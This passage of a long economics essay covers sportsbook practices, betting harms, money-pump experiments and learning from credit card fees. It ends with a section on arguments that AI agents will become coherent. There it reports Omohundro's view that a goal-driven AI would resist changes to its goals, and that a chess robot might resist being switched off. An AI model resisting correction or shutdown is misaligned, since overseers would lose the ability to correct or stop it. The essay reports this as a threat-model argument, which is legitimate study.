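Operators have good reason to look after a small group of customers. According to figures from David Forrest and Ian McHale that Brown and colleagues cite, the top 5 percent of British sports bettors provide 64 percent of sportsbooks' revenue, so each brings in as much, on average, as about 34 of the other customers. Some of these top bettors are simply rich. But, as with the curse of debiasing, a sportsbook would lose far more by helping its heaviest losers cut back than by driving away the same number of casual bettors.

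At the other extreme, a bettor who picks the winner 55 percent of the time on the standard even bet makes about 5 cents per dollar bet, at the sportsbook's expense. Sportsbooks commonly respond by limiting how much winning customers can bet, sometimes to a few dollars.

This reverses the market selection described earlier, in which Ann, who knew the odds of a coin, won Bob's money by betting against him. A sportsbook is the other side of every bet, so it can turn Ann away and still accept bets from Bob, who then loses his money to the sportsbook instead of to Ann. Bettors with accurate beliefs then have less influence over the odds, and the customers who remain are, on average, worse at betting than those who signed up.

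### Savings and entertainment

American states legalised sports betting at different times after the Supreme Court lifted a federal ban in 2018, so researchers can compare households in states that had legalised it with those elsewhere. Scott Baker and colleagues found in 2024 that savings fell more in states with legal betting. They estimated that each extra dollar of online sports betting reduced a household's net savings by 99 cents, as reported by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). Households already short of money also ran up more credit card debt and overdrafts.

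Using credit records, Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues found that online betting lowered credit scores by an average of 12 points and added about one bankruptcy per 10,000 at-risk adults each quarter, according to the Stanford Initiative for Financial Decision-Making. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports in *Sensible sports betting* (2026) that such financial effects are larger among young men and financially vulnerable households.

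These studies are fairly strong evidence that legal betting harmed some households' finances, but a fall in savings doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because people also save less when they start spending more on holidays. In a presentation, Brown and colleagues quote David Forman of the American Gaming Association, the industry's trade group, as saying that sports betting is "an entertainment option" and not an investment.

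The entertainment argument deserves some weight. In Brown and colleagues' sample, 81 percent said betting made sport more fun to watch, and only 2 percent said they bet because they couldn't stop themselves. The median participant staked $153 a week, which at the average rate of loss costs about $11.50 a week, roughly the price of a cinema ticket.

However, a cinema customer knows the price, while the average bettor in the study thought the entertainment was free, and 39 percent said one reason they bet was to win money on average. Some of them would probably still bet if they knew the real cost. Brown and colleagues estimate that the best single tax to offset these mistakes would be about 5 cents per dollar bet, more than twice the current average. It would reduce betting by 31 percent, so most betting would continue. But the tax would also charge people who don't overestimate their returns,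 including the 9 percent who were too pessimistic, and would do too little for the 10 percent who overestimated theirs by more than 20 cents on the dollar.

### Limits and self-exclusion

Most American states with legal betting require sportsbooks to let customers limit their own betting. Unlike with the broker's limits, a customer who raises one of these has to wait before the change takes effect. In Brown and colleagues' sample, 93 percent had heard of such limits but only 7 percent had ever set one. When the researchers required half the participants to choose a limit, some picked one that would restrict them, but many who thought they had a self-control problem picked one that wouldn't. They often didn't know how much they would want to bet in the coming weeks.

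Sportsbooks also offer customers a summary of their past wins and losses. In the same experiment, these summaries did not make people's forecasts more realistic. On average, people already remembered their results accurately enough, or thought they had done worse than they had, but they expected to do better in the future. Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, a report for the trade site InGame, writes that most responsible-gambling tools had no effect among nearly 25,000 Australian bettors. Bettors who were losing moved to longer odds, as one would expect if they hoped to win everything back with one bet.

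Self-exclusion is a stronger commitment. In Britain, a person who registers with GAMSTOP can't use any licensed gambling website for at least six months and can't cancel during that time. This would solve the problem in Barberis's model for a gambler who foresees it. People who exclude themselves often report gambling less, but they had already decided to stop, so it is difficult to tell how much the block itself helped. The block also doesn't cover unlicensed sites. Only about 10 percent of problem gamblers ask for help, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, although online searches for help rose 23 percent above the expected level after US states legalised sports betting.

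Stake limits protect people who don't foresee their own behaviour. In 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2. Gamblers spent much less on those machines, and the bookmaker William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops, which suggests the shops had depended heavily on large stakes. The drop in spending doesn't show how much harm the limit prevented, because people could gamble on other machines or on their phones instead. In 2025 Britain extended limits to online slots, with a maximum of £5 a spin, or £2 for people under 25. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may also restrict loot boxes, the random prizes that players buy in video games.

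### Prediction markets

American bettors can now use prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket instead of sportsbooks. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Many of the contracts are on sports results, and these provide 89 percent of Kalshi's fee revenue. The Stanford Initiative for Financial Decision-Making cites an estimate that the two companies handled $61 billion of trades from January to April 2026, compared with $51 billion in all of 2025.

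An exchange earns fees from trades between its customers, so unlike a sportsbook it doesn't lose money when one of them wins. It has little reason to restrict Ann, who can go back to taking Bob's money, and her trades should make prices more accurate. But Bob may not be better off. He could lose to better-informed traders as well as paying fees, and the exchange still earns more if he keeps trading after he planned to stop.

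Prediction markets also avoid many state gambling protections. The exchanges operate under federal rules for financial contracts and say state betting laws don't apply to them, which would let them offer sports contracts even in states that ban sportsbooks. Nevada, New Jersey and other states have challenged this in court. If the exchanges are right, a state that raised its betting tax or required stricter limits might push some of its heaviest bettors to a market it can't regulate.

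## The view that inconsistency is seldom costly

On a third view, most inconsistent choices cost people little or nothing. Hardly anyone exploits these choices, so people have little reason to change. Casinos, gyms and card companies build products around particular mistakes, so their examples may overstate what inconsistency costs elsewhere.

### A search for victims

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the academic literature for evidence that inconsistency does people material harm. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and circular preferences showed anyone repeatedly losing money through circular choices.

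They also looked at preference reversals, which are easier to produce in a laboratory. Suppose a woman would choose lottery ticket A, with a good chance of a small prize, over ticket B, with a small chance of a large one. But she says she would sell A for no less than $3 and B for no less than $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. She then has no ticket and $2 less. Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four tested whether reversals cost people money, and in all four the reversals or their cost fell once a trader began to exploit them.

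Framing effects occur when people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently. The psychologists searched for evidence that these effects leave people worse off and found only some negotiation exercises in which the number of deals could affect students' grades. About 200 publications on how irrelevant extra options change people's choices contained no such evidence. The psychologists then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples they had missed. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look, a study in which people placed imaginary bets that broke a basic rule of probability.

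Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or may have looked for them, found nothing and not published. Journals are also unlikely to report such losses, because a trader who found someone to exploit would have no reason to write an article about it. The searches also did not cover time inconsistency, although DellaVigna and Malmendier had already estimated how much it lost gym members.

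Some choices only look inconsistent. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple seems to reverse his preference between an apple and nothing, but he is following the same rule of good manners both times. Arkes and colleagues also describe a model of an animal choosing where to feed in winter, in which the places with more food also have more predators. At most levels of stored energy, the choices that give the animal the best chance of surviving are circular, as when it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

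Removing every inconsistency would also take a lot of work. A person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs, which form nearly 4.5 million pairs. Checking them all at one pair a second, eight hours a day, would take about 156 days.

Consistency might not be worth much, because consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those who gave more consistent probabilities were no closer to the medical evidence, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

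### Did inconsistent people earn more?

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, found that inconsistent people did better than consistent ones. They gave 881 people in Canada 40 choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later, and 32 choices involving gambles. They counted people as time-inconsistent if their answers changed when both payments moved further into the future. This broad definition covered 758 people, whose choices were worth on average $213 more in total than those of the consistent people. The best and worst totals in the whole group differed by $1,159.

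Two of the question sets show how this can happen. The first had five questions, each offering a choice between $65 today and a sum 5 to 200 percent larger in a year. The second offered the same choices with both dates a year later. The table gives the value of three people's answers at 5 percent interest.

| Person | Today or in a year | In one year or two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the $65 | $325 | $310 | $635 |
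| Takes $65 today, but waits when both dates are in the future | $325 | $516 | $841 |
| Always waits | $542 | $516 | $1,058 |

Only the second person is inconsistent, and he does better than the consistently impatient person but worse than the consistently patient one. Consistent people in the experiment were more often impatient than patient. In one comparison, 36 percent of them always took the early payment and 23 percent always waited.

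So the result mainly shows that impatience costs money, as the earlier savings example did. Patience may not explain the whole result, because time-inconsistent people also did about $14 better on the gambles, where patience should not matter. But the experiment shows little about present bias in particular, because only 211 of the 758 changed their answers solely in the direction that present bias predicts.

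### What happens when dealers compete

The woman with A, B and C loses money because only one dealer makes her offers. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes a man who thinks that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. If many shops sell apples, he pays the ordinary price. He pays more only if he thinks the apple must come from one particular farm, whose owner can then charge him as much as he is willing to pay.

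Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a similar result for people who are inconsistent over time. In a competitive market without trading costs, no series of trades can leave such a person with strictly less than she started with, even if she is completely wrong about how she will behave.

Laibson's example is a naive consumer with a β of 0.5, a δ of 1 and logarithmic utility. She starts with 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. The table shows what she ends up with for each day if a single trader makes all the offers, and if traders compete.

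| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day, the consumer wants equal amounts on the second and third days. A single trader arranges this and keeps 0.17 units, the most he can take without her refusing. On the second day, she wants more for that day, so he moves consumption back and keeps another 0.16 units. She ends up with less on all three days. If traders compete instead, they swap units one for one, so her total stays at six units and she finishes where she began.

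Competition doesn't protect her from every bad outcome. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units instead. On the first day she moves half a unit forward from the second, and on the second she moves half a unit forward from the third. She again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because she has more on the first day. But if she had known on the first day what she would do on the second, she would have preferred to keep what she had, and she is worse off on the other two days as well.

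The theorem also requires that a person's overall satisfaction be the sum of a separate amount for each period, as in the formula for present bias. This rules out habits, where what someone consumes today affects how much she enjoys what she consumes tomorrow. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes a different condition that would also protect her.

Trading costs make a bigger difference. If each trade with the competing traders cost 0.05 units, the naive consumer would still make both trades and end up with 2.95, 1.95 and 1. Someone who puts money into a savings account and then pays a penalty to take it out early does much the same. A sophisticated consumer would know that she would reverse the first trade, so she wouldn't make it. Yariv and Laibson's 2004 version of *Safety in Markets* concludes that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for people with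 inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

This is a problem for the view that losses teach people to be consistent. A single trader would take almost 6 percent of what the naive consumer owns, which might make her wonder what had gone wrong, but competing traders take nothing, so she has no loss to learn from. She also doesn't lose wealth to more consistent people through these trades, although she may still fall behind them by saving less. Laibson and Yariv point out that in a competitive market we wouldn't see people trade themselves into poverty even if they were inconsistent. This undercuts an argument economists sometimes make, that people must be consistent because we rarely see this happen.

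### Ways out of a money pump

Even a dealer without rivals would find it hard to run a money pump for long. He would have to know the woman's ranking and have all three items to offer. Once she noticed her loss, she could refuse to deal with him, or think harder about the items and decide which she likes best.

She could also keep her circular preferences and adopt a rule never to accept something she likes less than an item she has already given up. Starting with A, she would pay $1 for C but then refuse B, because she has already given up A, which she prefers to B. To follow this rule, she only needs to remember what she has owned, not predict the dealer's next offer. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) proved more generally that behaviour can break all the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps.

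Philosophers have replied with money pumps that work even on people who look ahead, like that of the dealer who charges $1 to go away. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) each describe one. *Money-Pump Arguments* also rejects the objection that a rational person could escape by making a plan and sticking to it. These arguments matter for whether circular preferences are rational, but they are not much use to a shopkeeper, whose customers don't know every offer in advance and can leave.

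### The price of inconsistent grocery shopping

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) calculated how much money a trader could in theory extract from ordinary shoppers. Suppose coffee costs $5 and cereal $4 in June, and the prices swap in July. A shopper buys two packs of coffee and one of cereal in June, then one of coffee and two of cereal in July. She pays $14 each time, though the other basket would have cost $13. So in June she preferred the first basket to the cheaper second one, and in July she preferred the second to the cheaper first one.

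A trader who could buy each basket in the cheap month and sell it to the shopper in the expensive one would make $2 on her $28 of spending, or about 7 percent, which is the money pump index. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) explains the senses in which such a sum measures how far a consumer departs from a stable ranking. Echenique and colleagues call the trader fictional, and no one has observed such a loss. The shopper paid the same shelf prices as everyone else.

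The researchers used two years of records from 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern city, and 396 of the households contradicted themselves at least once. The index averaged about 6 percent, or $12.80 on average monthly spending of $213. But this figure applies only to periods with purchases that were inconsistent with each other. When they compared the 26 four-week periods two at a time, the average household that contradicted itself did so in only about 3 of the 325 pairs, so the amount at stake over the two years was much smaller than 6 percent of the food bill.

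Even these contradictions may not be real. Shoppers paid something other than the shelf price in 14 percent of purchases, mostly because of coupons. Price errors of that size could explain every contradiction in the data, though the statistical test makes it hard to find anyone inconsistent. Simulated households that divided their budgets at random almost never contradicted themselves, so behaviour without sensible preferences can look rational, as in Becker's example of random buying.

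### Do consistent people become richer?

The best evidence linking inconsistency to a substantial loss comes from the Netherlands, where Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that a one standard deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth.

The researchers gave 1,182 adults 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts. A computer would pick one account at random, with equal chances, and pay out only the points in it. Each choice had a different rate for trading points in one account for points in the other. The consistency score measures how much a person's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The grocery shopper would score 13/14, or about 0.93, because her contradiction disappears if she has only $13 to spend each month.

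A person can choose badly and still get a high score. Someone who put everything into the first account all 25 times would score 1, even though the second account was just as likely to pay and often offered more points. A low score can come from slips with the mouse or bad arithmetic.

The link between consistency and wealth held after Choi and colleagues controlled for current income, education, occupation and family structure. It barely changed when they also included past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test. This makes it less likely that consistent people are richer only because they earn more or take different risks. But the researchers did not make anyone more consistent and measure the effect on their wealth, so the link may not be causal. Managing more money may give people practice with this kind of problem, or careful people may both choose more consistently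 in the experiment and build more wealth.

Choi and colleagues think the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. That seems plausible, and it would mean that poor decisions are expensive, but not that anyone had exploited the contradictions. Someone who makes careless choices in the experiment might also pick a bad mortgage, and would lose money on it even if he never contradicted himself again.

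### Overpaying without a money pump

Most credit card fees don't come from money pumps, so these small losses are consistent with the $11.9 billion a year that limits on such fees saved American customers. The woman with A, B and C knows and accepts the price of each swap, but loses money because of how her preferences fit together. A customer who pays an unexpected late fee has usually overlooked the fee or wrongly expected to pay on time.

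Competition protects people only on the prices they compare, so it can eliminate Dutch books and still leave hidden add-on fees in place. Laibson presents both results in the same lecture.

Gym memberships and forgotten subscriptions fit the exception for trading costs. People can be exploited in a competitive market when they find it hard to change course and are wrong about what they will do. Both are true of a naive member who keeps putting off cancelling.

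The third view is therefore convincing for circular preferences and for most small contradictions between choices. It is much weaker for present bias combined with a bad forecast of one's own behavior, which firms exploit every month. But a gym member who corrects her forecast can stop overpaying by switching to ten-visit passes, even if she remains just as inconsistent.

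## Whether people who pay for inconsistency become more consistent

A gym member who realises that she has wasted $600 might switch to ten-visit passes, start going as often as she planned, or hire a trainer who charges for missed sessions because she knows she won't go otherwise. She stops overpaying in all three cases, but she becomes more consistent only in the second, where she follows her plan without outside pressure.

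### Money pumps in the laboratory

The most direct test is to run a money pump on volunteers and see whether they become more consistent. Researchers have done this with preference reversals. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) gives a typical pair of bets. The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot, perhaps because naming a price makes them think about the $16.

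Playing for real money does little to reduce preference reversals. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who discovered the pattern, found it again among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In a 1979 experiment by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, the usual reversal appeared in 29 percent of choices by people who received a flat $7 and 26 percent of choices by people who played for real money.

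One explanation is that these reversals cost almost nothing. Glenn Harrison calculated that the average loss in such experiments was less than a cent per decision. Braga thinks the figure could be much higher but doubts that its size matters much, because people probably don't notice the loss. When Harrison doubled the expected cost of naming a wrong price, people reversed about as often as before.

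A money pump makes the loss from inconsistency obvious. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien gave people the same six pairs of bets twice. After the first run, the researchers exploited every reversal in one group, where a person had chosen one bet but priced the other higher. They sold her the bet she had priced higher, swapped it for the one she had chosen, and bought that one back for less. The other group played without a money pump.

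| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The amount a trader could take from the average person is the number of reversals multiplied by the price gap. This amount fell 64 percent in the money pump group, from about $7.90 to $2.80. But it also fell 37 percent among people who had only practiced, and the two groups reversed about equally often in the second run.

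Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got a faster result in 1990 by repeating the money pump on the same pair of bets until each person's answers were consistent. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 losing rounds. The effect carried over to new bets, with 16 people reversing on the second pair and seven on the third. On the third pair, one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not. This comparison probably understates the effect of losing money, because those 43 had been more consistent from the start.

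What they learned is less clear. Nobody in Chu and Chu's experiment played the bets, so people could protect themselves by always putting the higher price on the bet they had chosen, without thinking about which bet they wanted. Their preferences may also have been stable all along. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed earlier experiments and found that a model of stable preferences with random errors fitted the data very well when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully. If so, the money pump made people more careful without changing their preferences.

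A later experiment by Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren suggests that people learned something broader. After losing money on ordinary bets, they also gave more consistent answers about imaginary gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering the prices they put on long shots. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren found that explaining a money pump with made-up examples also made people more consistent, even though they lost no money.

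These experiments are good evidence that people can quickly become more consistent when the loss is immediate and obvious. Shops and banks rarely give such clear feedback. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that people usually meet open money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think most of us avoid these tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers on the doorstep, rather than by having consistent preferences.

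### Repeated auctions

Ordinary markets might still improve people's choices through repetition. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had groups of five people sell bets in an auction. The person with the lowest asking price sold her bet for the second-lowest price, and the others played theirs. They auctioned each bet five times in a row. Of 60 choices, 29 contradicted the person's first asking price and 18 contradicted the fifth. Those 18 went in both directions about equally, as they might if people were making random mistakes.

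But some of this improvement may have come from people copying the auction price. That price is lower than most people's asking price, so anyone who takes it as a hint about what the bet is worth will ask for less next time. Asking prices for long shots can fall the most, which reduces the usual reversal even if nobody has thought harder about the bets. Asking prices in Cox and Grether's auctions did move towards earlier market prices.

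An auction also leaves many mistakes unpunished. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to someone who bids $8, and all the winners pay the same price. If the price is $6, she overpays by a dollar and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $4, she still gains a dollar despite her mistake. If the price is $9, she doesn't get the mug, so she loses nothing. Even someone who learns from every loss will therefore correct her bid only if the price falls between $5 and $8. After many rounds, the market price can be close to what it would be if everyone bid sensibly, even though many individual bids are still wrong.

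Loomes and colleagues ran their own repeated markets and controlled for copying. The gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decline. This is evidence against the idea that market experience makes people consistent in general.

### Experienced traders

The economist John List studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one already owns it, among people with years of practice trading at sports card markets. If an experimenter gives each person one of two similar items at random and then offers swaps, about half should accept, because about half will have received the item they like less, but usually far fewer do. List found in 2003 that the most experienced dealers didn't have this reluctance to trade.

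The endowment effect is a kind of inconsistency, because a person's ranking of two items depends on which one she is holding. She turns down swaps instead of paying for them, so the effect doesn't expose her to a money pump. She loses only the benefit of trades she never makes, and that loss is hard to notice.

Dealers might differ from other people because of market selection as well as experience. People who hate parting with things are unlikely to become dealers, and dealers who are reluctant to sell will not stay in business for long. Later research by List, Ali Hortaçsu and others addressed this by paying people with little trading experience to trade on eBay for two months. According to PsyPost, their endowment effect shrank, and their brain activity when selling came to resemble that of experienced traders. This suggests that practice itself has an effect.

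Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, offer a different account of what traders learn. They distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and they think the second matters more. A newcomer who prefers a pen to her mug may still keep the mug because she suspects a catch in the offer. After a few harmless trades she will swap freely, although her preference hasn't changed.

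There is some evidence for a wider effect. In *The Market*, List and Millimet directly tested the consistency of preferences in a field experiment with over 800 people and found that market experience improved it. But in 2002 List had found that professional card dealers could value a set of cards less when it included extra, poorer ones. Dealers who have learned to trade their cards willingly can apparently still misjudge what a set is worth.

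### Credit card fees

Most people don't trade for a living as dealers do, but they see the cost of their financial mistakes on their bills. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) followed about 128,000 credit card accounts at a large US bank from 2002 to 2004. Fees for paying late, exceeding the credit limit or withdrawing cash came to about $14 a month on new accounts and fell by about 75 percent over the first four years of an account.

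| Fee | Accounts paying it each month when new | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

This is probably the best evidence that ordinary customers learn from the fees they pay. It is not an experiment, so something else could have caused the decline, but Agarwal and colleagues checked the most likely alternatives. New customers did not have noticeably worse credit scores or spend more. Moving home raised fee payments by only a percentage point or two, and customers who had paid a fee every month for six months were only 2 percent less likely to use the card the next month.

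The timing of the fees also suggests learning. Someone who had just paid a late fee was about 40 percent less likely than the average customer to pay another the next month, and was especially likely to pay that bill more than two weeks early. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this learning faded by 10 to 20 percent each month, which would leave 7 to 28 percent of it after a year. Two years after a fee, customers who had paid one were about 20 percent more likely than average to pay another, because some people are more prone to fees than others.

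Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues found the same pattern at video rental shops, with smaller effects. Customers who had paid a fine for returning a film late were 8.8 percent less likely to pay one on their next visit, but only 4.3 percent less likely on the visit after that. In both cases, people seem to have become more careful only for a while.

The learning was also narrow. Paying one type of credit card fee reduced the chance of paying a different type the next month by only 4 to 10 percent. Customers with several cards learned at about the same rate as those with only one, which would be surprising if people learned general lessons about credit cards. They may mostly learn the details of one account, such as when the bill is due, or eventually set up an automatic payment.

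High-income customers learned more than twice as fast as low-income customers. The effect of a fee on their later payments took nearly six months to fall by half, compared with a little over two months for low-income customers. Agarwal and colleagues cannot say why. People with little money may remember the last fee and still be unable to pay on time. Whatever the reason, learning gave the least protection to low-income customers, who probably found the fees hardest to afford.

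The customers in this study mostly learned to avoid particular charges. After four years, the average account still incurred a late fee about once every 14 months. It is hard to tell from their bills whether these people became more consistent in any wider sense, since someone who always pays on time may still borrow more than she planned.

### Learning to predict oneself

Payday loans give a clearer view of self-control, because borrowers can say whether they expect to borrow again. These small, expensive loans fall due on the borrower's next payday, when many people take out another. Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked customers of a large payday lender to predict their own borrowing, then checked what they did. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three-quarters were right on average, although experts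 the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected most borrowers to be far too optimistic.

The borrowers also valued a reward for staying out of debt at more than they were likely to earn from it. Both they and the bettors who were offered a bonus for betting less seem to have known that they would be tempted to borrow or bet more than they wanted to.

In the present-bias model, experience had brought borrowers' beliefs about β close to its true value without raising β itself, which made them sophisticated but no more consistent. A lender can still profit from their borrowing, though no longer from their false forecasts. The study compared people with different amounts of experience, so part of the difference may have arisen because the worst forecasters had stopped borrowing or had defaulted.

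A person who has learned that she will break her plans can try to bind herself to them. If she does, her behaviour will look more consistent, but she will keep needing the constraint to stick to the plan. Because people can seek commitment when they expect to break their plans, demand for it might seem to show how many people understand their own bias.

Taking a commitment contract turns out to be a poor sign that someone is time-inconsistent and knows it. In a 2022 study, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered such contracts to 1,248 members of a gym. Many people took contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and these contracts increased their visits. But about half of these people also took contracts that penalised them for going too often, and someone who wants help getting to the gym has no obvious use for both. People who took the contracts were also not much more time-inconsistent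 than the rest, or more aware of their inconsistency. When the researchers made some members more aware of how far they overestimated their own attendance, demand for the contracts fell.

Commitment can even harm people who are only partly aware of their bias. The exerciser with a β of 0.6 falls 1.2 units short of getting up, so a fine of 2 units would work. If she thinks her β is 0.7, she expects to fall only 0.4 units short and may choose a fine of 1 unit. She then stays in bed and pays the fine. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering their contracts left members worse off overall, and that a simple payment for each visit would have been a better way to raise attendance by the same amount.

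Some people may still benefit from commitment. The payday borrowers valued an incentive that rewarded success, and many people may choose a penalty that suits them. But buying a commitment product is weak evidence that someone has learned from her losses, and weaker evidence that she will now do what she planned.

### Why people stop learning

People learn most easily when a loss soon follows the mistake and has an obvious cause, as with a late fee. Even yearly feedback can be enough if the comparison is fairly clear. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which Americans choosing prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the public health programme for older people, cut their overspending by about 55 percent in their second year. But when a loss depends on a rare event, people can forget before the next one. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which more households bought flood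 insurance after a flood, but take-up drifted back to its old level over about eight years.

A single broken plan also has many possible explanations. Suppose someone plans to exercise on ten mornings and goes on four. She had a cold on one of the mornings she missed, slept badly before two others, and had early meetings on two more. If she leaves out those five, she went on four of the remaining five, and may conclude that her plans are 80 percent reliable. Even though each excuse could be true, she is wrong to expect fewer of them next month.

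People overestimate their own memory even after a lifetime of experience with it, perhaps because someone who forgets something may never notice. In an experiment by Keith Ericson, people could collect a payment if they remembered to claim it later. Many forgot, and they had underestimated how likely this was. A forgotten subscription can also go unnoticed, because the only feedback is a line on a bank statement that the subscriber may not read.

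People also have little reason to learn from small losses, such as the dollar a month that the inconsistent grocery shopper overpaid. That explanation is less convincing for the fees on a new credit card, which averaged $14 a month and still took years to fall.

### Fees that fade and fees that replace them

Gabaix and Laibson extended their model of hidden add-on prices to customers who learn. Suppose each customer of a bank could be charged a $30 fee 12 times a year, and avoiding the fee takes $3 worth of effort each time. Sophisticated customers always avoid it, which takes $36 worth of effort a year. Myopic customers pay the fee T times before they learn to avoid it.

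If α is the share of myopic customers, the bank collects an average of α × $30 × T per customer. Competition turns this money into a discount, and hidden fees survive if the discount is worth more to informed customers than the effort of avoiding the fees. When both types of customer face the same number of chances, N, the condition is

α > (e/p̄) × (N/T)

where e is the effort of avoiding one fee and p̄ is the size of the fee. Without learning, T equals N and the condition is the same as in the hotel example. Learning makes T smaller, so hidden fees need a larger share of myopic customers to survive.

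| Fees a myopic customer pays before learning | Myopic share above which hidden fees survive |
|---|---|
| 12 (never learns) | 10% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 1 | More than 100%, so never |

People who learn fast enough can make honest pricing profitable, even if they all start out myopic. A customer who learns to avoid the fee after paying it once brings the bank only $30, too little to fund a discount that informed customers would want.

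The extension leaves out forgetting, which has the opposite effect. Suppose a customer learns after two fees but forgets twice during the year, and pays two more fees each time. She pays six in total, and the threshold falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. Given how quickly the lesson faded for real cardholders, a bank might be able to keep its fees hidden even though nearly all its customers have learned about them at some point.

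Gabaix and Laibson think individual fees have a life cycle. When a fee is new, few people know about it, and firms hide it and charge well above cost. As customers learn, the share of myopic customers falls until some firm can profit by advertising a lower fee, and eventually customers no longer pay the fee unknowingly. This is a conjecture, and they gave no data on how long any fee took to go through these stages.

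Gabaix and Laibson expect hidden fees as a whole to last much longer than any one fee. New customers keep arriving, and experienced ones forget or get distracted. The most important reason, in their view, is that firms develop new ways of hiding prices. When they wrote in 2006, banks had only recently come to rely heavily on fees.

In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of credit card accounts, 31 percent were less than a year old and another 20 percent were less than two years old, so about half the bank's customers were still at the stage when people pay the most in fees. Paying one type of fee also did so little to help people avoid another that a bank introducing an unfamiliar fee in place of an old one could expect even long-standing customers to start learning almost from scratch.

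## The view that competition will make AI agents coherent

A cardholder who has just paid a late fee is careful for a few months and then forgets. An AI agent doesn't have to forget, and a capable one might look for its own weaknesses before anyone took money from it. Several researchers have argued that advanced AI agents will therefore become coherent, though they give different accounts of who would correct them.

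### Repairing flaws before anyone exploits them

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AI systems with goals will tend to improve themselves, and that this will make them behave more and more like the rational agents of economics textbooks. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it.

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone with circular preferences between three cities will keep driving from one to the next, wasting time and energy even if nobody exploits them. Rivals also have an incentive to find such flaws and profit from them, so economic competition makes agents more rational, as natural selection does. But competition and natural selection act only on flaws that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself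 would consider every possible flaw and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

So Omohundro thought a system's own goals would push it toward coherence more than competition would. Those goals would also give it a reason to resist later changes to them, because a future version with different goals would work against its present ones. He warned that even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play chess.

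The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument about waste, rather than exploitation, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. If he had done the reverse, he would have saved two more lives and had $900,000 left. In general, if his choices don't fit a roughly constant price per life, he could save more people with the same money. No dealer is exploiting him, so competition between dealers would not prevent this loss.

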